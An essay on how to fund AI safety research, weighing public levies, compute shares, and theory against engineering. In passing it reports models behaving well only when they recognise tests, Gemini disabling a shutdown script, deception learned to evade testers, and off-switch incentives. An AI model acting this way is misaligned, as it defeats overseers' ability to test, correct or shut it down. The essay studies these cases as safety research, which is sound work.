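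Jones and Summers give two reasons to think that the marginal return on innovation as a whole is also high. The first is that nobody can predict well which projects will succeed. If reviewers can barely rank the good proposals, the next one funded will probably be about as good as the last. This argument is persuasive for a modest increase in funding but not for a large one, which would pay for proposals that reviewers can tell are weak.

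The other comes from models of growth. In the simplest ones, twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth, so the marginal return equals the average. Jones and Summers also use a more realistic model, in which

marginal ratio = average ratio × σ/(1 + (σ − θ)·g/r)

Here σ is the percentage by which innovation rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. The term θ is positive if existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find and negative if it makes them harder to find. With σ at 0.9 and θ at 0, an extra dollar returns $9.0, compared with an average of $13.3. Other pairs of values that fit past growth give returns from $3.7 to $11.4. In the $3.7 case, doubling the number of researchers would raise innovation by only 17%.

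All of these returns are well above a dollar, but they are calculated from the $13.3 baseline, which makes no allowance for delay or new equipment. Economists also do not know the values of σ and θ for innovation as a whole, let alone for basic and applied research separately.

The NIH study comes closest to measuring a marginal return, because grants near the cutoff are the ones the NIH would add or drop if its budget changed slightly. Fieldhouse and Mertens also measured the effect of changes in spending, but they averaged it over more than 70 years. Neither study compares an extra dollar of basic research with an extra dollar of applied research.

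### Could these estimates set an overhead rate?

Weinberg left the overhead rate to politicians, but in principle a government could calculate it. Basic research should grow until the last dollar spent on it returns no more than the last dollar spent on applied research. Let *B* be spending on basic research, *A* spending on applied research and *Y* national income. Suppose that 1% more basic research raises income by *a*%, and that 1% more applied research raises it by *b*%. An extra dollar then adds aY/B if it goes to basic research and bY/A if it goes to applied. The two are equal when

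B/A = a/b

If *a* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.05, for example, the best rate would be 20%. If the benefits of basic research counted half as much because they came later, the best rate would be 10%.

No existing estimate comes close to providing these numbers. Fieldhouse and Mertens's results imply that 1% more non-defence government research of all kinds raises productivity by about 0.05% or 0.06%, but nobody has reliably divided that figure between basic and applied research. *Back to Basics* models the two separately, but its model is of French companies, so it would be rash to use it to set an American budget.

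Governments could learn more about these returns. Researchers could repeat the NIH study separately for committees that mostly review basic research and those that mostly review clinical research. Congress could also let some national laboratories charge 4% for research of their own choice and others 8%, and track the results for 20 years. The laboratories would have to agree on how to measure results, which they had not done by 2017.

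These methods would help most with mission-related research, such as genetics for medicine, where the benefits come within a few decades and mostly in one industry. Fieldhouse and Mertens followed each budget change for 15 years, so their method would miss nearly all the benefit of a discovery in cosmology that wasn't put to use for 50 years.

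## What counts as basic research in AI safety, and who should pay for it?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either because someone misuses them or because they act in ways nobody intended. One part of the field, alignment research, is about how to build systems that do what people want. The most capable systems today, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. Their developers can see what a network does but can't find out why just by reading its program. So the field includes both mathematicians who study how any goal-seeking machine would behave and engineers who test whether a product due for release next month will explain how to make a nerve agent.

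Most basic research in AI safety is mission-related, because AI developers and regulators can expect to need the understanding it provides. A charge on AI development would be a reasonable way to pay for some of it. But nobody knows the right rate, and companies can't yet say reliably how much safety research they already do.

### Sorting safety research

Work on AI fills all four cells of the table Stokes used to sort research by understanding and use.

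| | No use in view | A use in view |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Mathematics of how statistical models learn | Theory of when a machine would let people switch it off; most interpretability |
| Does not seek fundamental understanding | A hobbyist's collection of odd chatbot replies | Training a model to refuse dangerous requests; testing it before release |

Around 2000, the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe began working out how statistical models learn when many settings give the same results. He was not thinking about dangerous AI. About twenty years later, safety researchers began using his theory to study how new abilities appear during training.

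Theories of agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach a goal, more often start from a practical worry. For example, an agent that earns 10 points for finishing a job and none if someone switches it off first has a reason to block the switch. If it earns 10 points either way, it has no reason to block the switch or to keep it working. If it earns 11 points for being switched off, it may press the switch itself. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a scoring rule that avoids all these problems, but none of the rules they tried had every property they wanted.

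Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. In 2025 a team at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. The finding helps explain how neural networks compute, but it has no practical use for arithmetic. The same methods might also show whether a model is hiding something, and when a company uses them to check a model before release, the work becomes engineering.

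Safety is itself a use, so the top left cell is hard to fill. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. According to *Our priority research areas*, every project must help either to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions or to design systems that don't attempt them. A mathematician with a grant from this fund may care only about the theorem, and her work is then basic in the OECD's sense if we classify it by her purpose. If we classify by the funder's purpose, hardly any safety research counts as basic.

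Three projects that the Institute describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* show how hard the sorting can be:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It wants a working design, but it also has to find out how to train a checker with as little drive to act on its own as possible.
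- The economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are studying how rules, incentives and memory shape the behaviour of AI systems. This is economic theory, and they hope policymakers will use it.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. Theirs should settle on solutions with known probabilities, which would make the results of training easier to predict. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance.

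A physicist could call the Stanford project basic research, the Institute could call it alignment research, and an AI company might see it as a cheaper way to train its next product.

### What will companies pay for?

Companies have good commercial reasons to do some safety work. A bank won't buy a chatbot that reveals its customers' account details, and a model that ignores instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. Near-term safety engineering of this kind needs little public money because it helps companies sell their products.

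A general theory is different because every developer can use it. Suppose a mathematical result would cost $30 million to find, save each of five developers $10 million in testing, and be worth $200 million to everyone else because it prevents accidents. No developer would pay for it alone. The five could each pay $6 million and gain from it, but each would gain more if the other four paid.

The few companies at the frontier can reach an agreement more easily than hundreds of poultry farmers could. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund for outside safety research, with a little over $10 million from the four companies and some charities. But the companies in the example would agree only if the result cost less than the $50 million it saves them. If it cost $60 million, they would not fund it, even though it would be worth $250 million to society.

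Competition makes this worse, because a company that moves people and computers from new products to safety may fall behind. The economist Charles Jones calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). Each company keeps racing because it reasons that the race will continue even if it slows down, and that it may be more careful than its rivals.

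AI companies have published a lot of fundamental research, which poses a challenge for the market-failure argument. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described the design, training method and data of its GPT-3 model in 2020. In 2022 Google published scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. The Noahpinion article urges companies to be this open again, which suggests that they now hold more back. Nelson and Arrow would have expected this, since a company has less reason to share a finding once it is worth a lot of money to rivals.

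Companies still publish a good deal of safety research, including much of the best-known work on interpretability. Publishing helps them hire scientists who want to be known for their work, and it reassures customers and governments. A company also has a selfish reason to make its rivals safer, because one disaster could bring strict regulation for them all. So the market failure is only partial. Companies do fundamental safety research, but probably too little of it and on too narrow a range of topics, since they mostly study the kind of network they sell.

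Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a measure of how the company divides its computing power, or compute. About 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, as the Reuters journalist Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Nobody knows the best amount, so we can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic does too little safety research, but other companies can compare their own shares with them.

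### When safety research speeds up AI

Research that helps people control a system may also help them build a stronger one. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two clips looked more like a backflip. OpenAI later used the same idea, training on human preferences, to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which started the present commercial race.

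Interpretability has had smaller spillovers. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a network that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. Later that year a team at Stanford used a test based on induction heads to help design a faster type of language model.

*Safetywashing* (2024) tried to measure the overlap by checking whether dozens of models' scores on common safety benchmarks (standard tests) rose with the models' general abilities and the compute used to train them. For many benchmarks, the correlation was high. For example, a better-informed model will do better on a test of whether it repeats popular myths, even if nobody has worked on safety. A company could then present ordinary progress as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

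The study suggested that safety researchers should concentrate on what does not improve by itself as models get stronger. That is sensible, but as the study acknowledged, a low correlation with model capability does not make a benchmark good. A test with random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The correlations also concern tests, not research projects, so they don't show how much a particular theory or method would speed up AI.

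More recent work looks at budgets rather than test scores. Anthropic counted research that serves safety and capabilities equally as capability work, so its 6% is a cautious figure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who must fix a company's safety share before knowing how well safety research works. In the paper's main case, not knowing how productive the research is raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best fixed rule tested, whereas not knowing whether it also advances capabilities can raise that chance by 5.9 points. These numbers depend on assumed risks, but they are a reason to fund the proper classification of safety research.

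Spillovers also affect who should pay. If a safety method makes a product better, the company has a reason to develop it anyway, and public money would mostly replace private money. If the method makes systems safer without making them more capable, companies gain less from it, and it is less likely to speed up the race. Public funders should therefore favour work with small capability spillovers. They shouldn't require zero spillovers, since that would exclude much of interpretability and learning theory, where nobody can promise that a better understanding of networks will be used only for safety.

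### Who pays now?

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of public money for this research. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. The funded fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The Institute first said that another round would open in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. That makes it hard for a university to hire people whose jobs would depend on the fund.

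Other programmes have ranged from a few million pounds to £59 million.

| Funder and programme | Announced | Amount | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20 million | University research on safe machine learning |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 2024 | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees about AI systems |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety science | 2025 | $10 million | How to understand and test for safety |
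| Open Philanthropy, call for proposals | 2025 | About $40 million | Technical safety research of many kinds |
| AI Security Institute, systemic safety grants | 2025 | At most £4 million | Protecting hospitals, banks and other services |

ARIA is the British government's agency for high-risk research. Schmidt Sciences is the charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife Wendy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large American charitable funder. The last row covers mostly applied work. Its total is calculated as if all 20 projects in *Strengthening AI Resilience* got the maximum of £200,000.

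These amounts can't sensibly be added up. ARIA and Schmidt Sciences also support the Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the National Science Foundation's programme. Some of the sums cover several years, and some were plans that the funder may since have changed. The Foundation also funds plenty of mathematics and computer science that safety researchers use but that isn't labelled as safety research. Nobody publishes a reliable current total for AI safety research, let alone one that separates theory from engineering.

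Companies' own spending is probably much larger. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. If 6% of that went to safety, it would be about $250 million, or seven times the whole Alignment Project, not counting salaries. The estimate is rough because the 6% comes from one week in 2026, while the spending is from 2025.

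### Safety research as an overhead charge

Weinberg's overhead argument suits AI safety in one respect, which is that AI development is a practical programme that clearly needs this research. A developer who wants to put a system in charge of a power grid has to know how it will behave. The overhead charge would fund mission-related research, where the argument is strongest, so supporters would not have to show that a field as remote as cosmology helps engineers.

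But a company's overheads serve the company, and much of the benefit of safety research would go to people who never build or buy AI. A better comparison for that benefit is a tax on pollution, where those who create a risk pay to reduce it. The two comparisons support different rates. If safety theory would save developers $200 million and the public $5 billion, a government could justify charging developers up to $200 million as an overhead, and far more as a tax on the risk they create. The tax would also be fair even if developers never used the results.

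Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimated how large the second figure might be. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's national income per head. How much to spend depends on how far spending would reduce the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the chance of extinction from 0% to 2% and the avoidable share of that risk from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income a year, even with no value placed on future generations.

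For the United States, 1% of national income is about $300 billion, and spending at least that much was justified in 65% of the simulations. In 33% of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose for the risk and the effect of spending, neither of which anyone has measured. The spending would also cover every way of reducing the risk, not only research. His calculation is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but a legislature can't use it to decide how much to charge.

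### Promises of a fixed share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) makes the best-known demand for a fixed share. It calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Like the percentages Harry Johnson criticised in 1965, this fraction doesn't come from any estimate of what the last dollar would achieve. The target also covers much more than basic research, so a company could meet it entirely with product testing.

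OpenAI had already made a smaller promise in July 2023. It created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Less than a year later, the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1% to 2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

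OpenAI told American senators that its promise of 20% of its compute was for safety work across the whole company, not just one team. The wording was ambiguous enough to allow such disputes. One person told Fortune that nobody had settled whether the team would get 20% every year or 5% a year for four years, as Quartz also reported. Because the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, it shrank as a share of the company's total each time OpenAI bought more. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A promise of 20% of each year's spending would come to $10 billion that year.

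### Taxes and minimum shares

Most proposals since 2025 have been for rules that a company could not drop on its own. Charles Jones ended his study by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, to fund safety research, but he did not specify a rate.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. These minimums are part of its Plan A, which Planned Obsolescence, a blog on advanced AI, describes as an arms-control deal between the United States and China. IFP, a Washington think tank, prefers a rule that would take effect only if companies automated AI research to a point that created severe risks. The government would then give them incentives to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. The accord that six AI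 and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to internal controls and independent audits, but, as Gan points out, it does not set aside compute for safety research.

Even a tiny levy would raise a lot of money by this field's standards. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A 0.1% levy on that spending would raise at least $720 million, about 20 times the Alignment Project's budget. Amazon would pay $220 million and Microsoft $170 million. The field might struggle to spend that much well at first, because training new researchers takes years.

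Capital spending is a convenient base because listed companies report it, but it is crude. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so they would pay only indirectly, through higher prices. The base can also change quickly. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October 2026 because of late deliveries, which would have cut the levy by $5 million. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua, and investors may not tolerate that for long. If companies build less, they may create less new risk, so a somewhat smaller levy would make sense, but a sudden fall would hurt research groups just as it hurt Weinberg's physicists. Averaging the base over several years would help here too.

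### What would a company give up?

If a company must spend a minimum share of its compute on safety, that compute has to come from its other work. Gan's model compares taking it from serving customers with taking it from capability research. At the start, the company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into customers. If that split doesn't change, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts, and the chance of a catastrophe on the way is 75%. That very high figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is not a measurement.

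If customers give up enough for safety to get about 15%, the risk falls to 58%. If the company spends most of that budget early, when customers lose less and the knowledge protects everything that follows, the risk falls to 51%. If the risk started at 25%, early spending would lower it to 14%.

Taking the compute from capability research instead delays better products for everyone. Gan assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so halving that compute slows progress by only 29%. Slower progress also leaves more time for safety research before each new capability arrives. Under his main assumptions, capability research is always the better source of compute once it uses more than 64% of a company's total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying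 customers.

That would suggest slowing capability research, though the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. The answer also depends on the value placed on customers' services. The numbers are less reliable than the general point that a company already using most of its compute for research can fund more safety research without taking much from its customers.

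### Who would set the rate and judge relevance?

Companies know most about which research would help them, but they also have the most to gain from a generous definition of safety research. Suppose a company does 100 units of research, of which 6 are clearly for safety and 14 serve safety and capabilities equally. If the law requires a safety share of 20%, the company can comply by relabelling the 14 as safety research, without doing any new work. Anthropic chose to count such work as capability research, but a legal minimum would give every company a reason to count it as safety research.

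Auditors would have trouble catching this. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% relies on labels that staff applied as best they could for one week, and that the company plans its compute as a single pool rather than by task. A regulator would need agreed categories and year-round records before it could enforce any share.

Paying cash into an outside fund would avoid the relabelling problem, because the company would owe the same amount whatever it called its own research. A legislature could set the rate, as Congress does for the national laboratories, and let someone other than the companies choose the projects. The Alignment Project already works somewhat like this, though contributions are voluntary. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business support it alongside governments and charities, and the Institute, expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals. It is not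 free of conflicts of interest, since its advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board. But a panel with no ties to the companies might lack people who understand the work, because the field is so small.

Such a panel could judge relevance by asking whether developers other than the applicant's sponsor could use the result, and whether the result would mainly make systems safer or mainly make them stronger. It would sometimes get the answers wrong, particularly for theory. The companies would also need to give researchers access to their most advanced models as well as money, because a university team with a good grant may still be unable to study those models otherwise.

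## Should AI safety money go to theory or to near-term engineering?

Funders of AI safety should probably pay for both general theory and near-term engineering, because each could succeed where the other fails. The best split depends largely on how soon dangerous AI arrives, which nobody knows. Theory usually takes many years, so it is worth more if there is plenty of time. Engineering can help sooner, but its fixes may stop working as AI systems become more capable. AI systems have also begun to do some of the research, which could speed up either kind.

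### The case for theory

The main argument for theory is that a safety method may work on today's systems and fail on stronger ones. Suppose a developer penalises a model every time testers catch it lying. The model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to lie only when nobody will notice. As long as the testers catch every lie, the two outcomes look the same. In the second case, the model will start lying once it can fool the testers, and by then people may have put it in charge of something important.

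The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research, expects today's training methods to go badly wrong in this way if companies scale them up far enough. Its director, Paul Christiano, helped invent the method of training models on human preferences. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he wants a backup plan ready in case they do.

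ARC plans to predict what a neural network will do by analysing how it works, instead of running it many times and counting the results. This is easy for a simple system. The chance that 30 fair coins all land heads is one half to the power of 30, or about one in a billion. Measuring it by tossing coins would take billions of tosses. A model might likewise do something disastrous in response to one prompt in a billion. A tester who tries a million random prompts has only a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but a company that answers a billion prompts a day should expect it daily.

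The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, to which he gives less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks its work over the next few years might, for example, cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. These are his guesses about his own organisation, so a funder should treat them with some caution.

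The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress, but on much simpler problems than explaining a chatbot. One of its researchers wrote on its blog that its theoretical work moved faster in 2025 than at any time since 2022. Its methods can now compete with sampling, the equivalent of tossing the coins, on some mathematical problems. In the discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, one critic liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious programme that would improve the assumptions researchers make when they analyse a model, without aiming for a universal theory.

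Another theorist, the independent researcher John Wentworth, looks for concepts that any capable mind would learn, such as "tree", so that people could find and use them inside an unfamiliar AI system. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argued that early advanced AI is more likely to give plausible but mistaken advice about safety research than to sabotage it. According to Shallow Review, an online survey of the field, some learning theorists are trying to prove that a safety process with enough good data, training time and network capacity would produce a system that meets a given specification.

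Theorists also argue that adding people does not always speed up their work. If a proof needs five ideas, each takes two years, and each depends on the one before, five teams will still need about ten years. But five teams can test a model for five kinds of dangerous behaviour in the time one team needs to test for one. A funder who waits until theory is urgent may therefore be unable to get it in time, even with more money. Christiano expects a successful effort to delay dangerous AI would gain months or years, not decades, and people would spend much of that time dealing with emergencies.

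### The case for engineering

Engineers get faster feedback than theorists. An engineer who changes a model's training can find out within days whether the model lies less, while a theorist may work for years before learning that real systems do not meet her assumptions. Much of the theory of agents from the 2010s, for example, described ideal reasoners with explicit goals, but companies went on to build networks that learn from text. A proof that a system becomes safe with enough data is also little help if it requires more data than people could ever collect.

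Christiano's own estimates are a reason to fund a good deal of engineering. He gives existing methods a 20% to 30% chance of breaking down, which leaves a 70% to 80% chance that they are good enough in principle. He thinks AI could still take over in those cases if developers don't apply the methods well enough, and that developers could push the methods much harder than they do now. He would spend most of the field's effort on building a scientific understanding of AI systems and only a little on fundamentally new methods.

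But people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, gives the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. Later experiments and a better theory corrected the mistake, and nobody came to harm. Engineers cannot safely release a system that might seize power and wait to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the stronger one.

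The argument from feedback is strong for failures that people can observe and fix, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or reveals private data, but much weaker for failures that appear only once a system is powerful enough to do great harm.

### Why MIRI gave up on research as its main work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Nate Soares and colleagues studied off switches, was for years the best-known organisation working on AI safety theory. In January 2024 it announced that it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research from then on. MIRI (2024) judged that the field was very unlikely to learn how to control smarter-than-human AI in time to prevent human extinction, and politicians had become more interested than it had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking the guests to estimate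 the chance of doom. MIRI decided to press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

This does not count against theory alone, because MIRI had lost hope in engineering too. It had concentrated on the theory of agents from 2013, but between 2017 and 2020 it worked mainly on a programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

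MIRI's objection was also more about time than about whether theory could ever work. In a 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was nine years away. When the theory team left in June 2024, MIRI wrote in its newsletter that Soares and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer expected such work to produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". That December, MIRI (2024) said research at MIRI and elsewhere had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

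Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the decision. She thought research was what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term, and wanted it to use its experience of theory to help regulators write safety standards. A reader of the announcement objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and his progress would have looked sudden from the outside. This is a fair reply to the claim that the failures so far prove theory is hopeless, but a funder would also need some reason to expect a similar breakthrough in the next nine years.

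A halt to AI development would also make theory more useful, since someone would have to solve the alignment problem during the halt. Readers of the newsletter asked why MIRI was not keeping its theorists for that purpose. MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders did not have enough hope in the theorists' work to keep paying for it. Soares and Yudkowsky would prefer to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the enhanced people.

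Stopping and starting also disrupts research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the decision to close the team and then the search for grants and jobs had used up much of his research time that year.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers who study what happens inside AI models have the same disagreement. Some pursue "ambitious" interpretability, trying to understand a neural network fully, while others pursue "pragmatic" interpretability, using whatever partial understanding helps with a particular safety problem.

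Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope for a full understanding of neural networks. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that by September 2025 Nanda thought the most ambitious version of this idea was probably dead. Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", simple detectors that each look for one thing, such as signs of deception, in a network's internal activity. In December his team announced that it had changed direction. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team would now test its ideas on "proxy tasks", which stand in for a real safety goal and which researchers can measure on today's models.

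Some of the best evidence for this approach came from Anthropic, where researchers repaired a safety test without understanding most of the network they were testing. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with suspecting a test. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

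A more ambitious tool, the sparse autoencoder, had also disappointed DeepMind's team. It breaks a network's activity into separate features that people can try to name. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make these features a more accurate summary of the network, but they often did badly on practical tasks. For example, the team had predicted that detectors built from the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The tool was still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

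The researchers could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. For example, while Google's Gemini model was working through a set of maths problems, it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

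*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, defended the older goal. Gao argued that someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's models, and people who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing whether it will still work on those systems.

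His evidence was a comparison with a well-known result from 2022, in which researchers traced how a small language model performed one simple task. Their explanation involved more than two dozen of the model's "attention heads", with over 1,500 channels in total, and left out a whole class of the network's other parts. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their explanations also pass a slightly stricter test.

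Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the 2022 team studied an existing one. He also wrote that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. His next goal is a fully understandable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

One reader replied that full understanding is impossible, because an AI system contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Another reader thought that pragmatic methods would eventually reach a limit. If a company uses a lie detector to decide which models to keep, it will tend to keep models whose lies the detector misses. Someone who understood the network might be able to remove the cause of the lying instead.

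Nanda's examples are good evidence that partial understanding helps now. Gao's results show that researchers can understand some small models much better than they could in 2022. But the two sides mainly disagree about whether ambitious methods will work on the most capable models in time, and neither set of results provides much evidence about that.

They also disagree less about funding than the labels suggest. DeepMind's team agrees that part of the field should do curiosity-driven research, but thinks too many people already do, because they enjoy it. The reader who called full understanding impossible still wanted someone to fund most of the ambitious projects, since their results are more likely to apply to future systems.

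Events in 2026 did not settle the argument. AlgZoo, released in January, is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters (adjustable numbers) that nobody had yet explained. The largest models have trillions. The ambitious approach therefore looks unlikely to succeed quickly, although size might not matter much for a method that works automatically. The blogger yogesh warned in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers who judge their work by scores will end up improving the scores and stop trying to understand the models. Christiano counted both ambitious interpretability and ARC's research among the few approaches that might still work if existing methods failed, though he thinks ARC's is much more likely to succeed.

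### An example with three arrival dates

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in 3, 8 or 20 years. The table gives invented probabilities for each date, for theory being ready by then, and for engineering being good enough by then. With more time, theory becomes much more likely to be ready, but the chances for engineering improve less because the systems it has to make safe are improving too.

| Arrival | Chance of this date | Chance if AI comes sooner | Theory is ready | Engineering is enough |
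|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 8 years | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 years | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

With the first set of dates, theory's overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.385. The same calculation for engineering gives 0.39, which is nearly the same. If dangerous AI is likely to come sooner, theory's chance falls to 0.19, while engineering's falls only to 0.345.

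The result is sensitive to the probability given to the earliest arrival date. If the chance of arrival in 8 years stays at 0.3, theory and engineering tie when the chance of arrival in 3 years is 0.29, and engineering is ahead when it is higher. Sensible people could easily disagree about whether the 3-year chance is above or below 0.29.

Automated research could also change the result. Suppose AI systems speed up theory and raise its chance of being ready in 3 years from 0.05 to 0.25. With the sooner dates, theory's total rises from 0.19 to 0.31, still below engineering's. With the original dates, it rises to 0.445 and overtakes engineering's. But AI would presumably help engineers too. If their chance of success in 3 years rose from 0.3 to 0.4, engineering's total with the sooner dates would be 0.405.

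A funder choosing where to put the next grant has to compare marginal gains, which these totals, like average returns, do not show. Suppose another $10 million would raise theory's chance at every date by 0.02, because few people work on it, and engineering's by 0.005, because companies already spend heavily on it. Theory would then be the better use of the grant, even with the sooner dates and a total of only 0.19. Engineering would be the better use if every good theorist already had a grant and more money for theory could only pay for weak proposals.

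She also has to consider the case where both kinds of work continue. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.61 with the original dates and 0.46 with the sooner ones, well above the chance for either alone. Improving theory then helps only when engineering fails, so with the sooner dates the $10 million grant to theory raises the chance of at least one success by about 0.013, not 0.02. The same grant to engineering raises it by about 0.004.

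It is generous to assume that theory and engineering succeed or fail independently, since both could fail for the same reason, such as companies ignoring the results. But they can also help each other. Suppose engineers cannot make the first dangerous systems permanently safe, but can keep them under control for five years. With the sooner dates, everything that would have gone wrong in year 3 is delayed until year 8, and the chance that theory is ready in time rises from 0.19 to 0.34. Theorists can also tell engineers which of their tests are likely to stop working.

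### What do forecasters expect?

Current forecasts differ enough to support either set of dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for forecasters with good records. Both dates are later than the 20-year case in the example, so they favour theory.

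The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, where length is the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, AI would go from completing two-day tasks to completing year-long ones in about two and a half years. That would favour funding engineering, or theory that AI can speed up.

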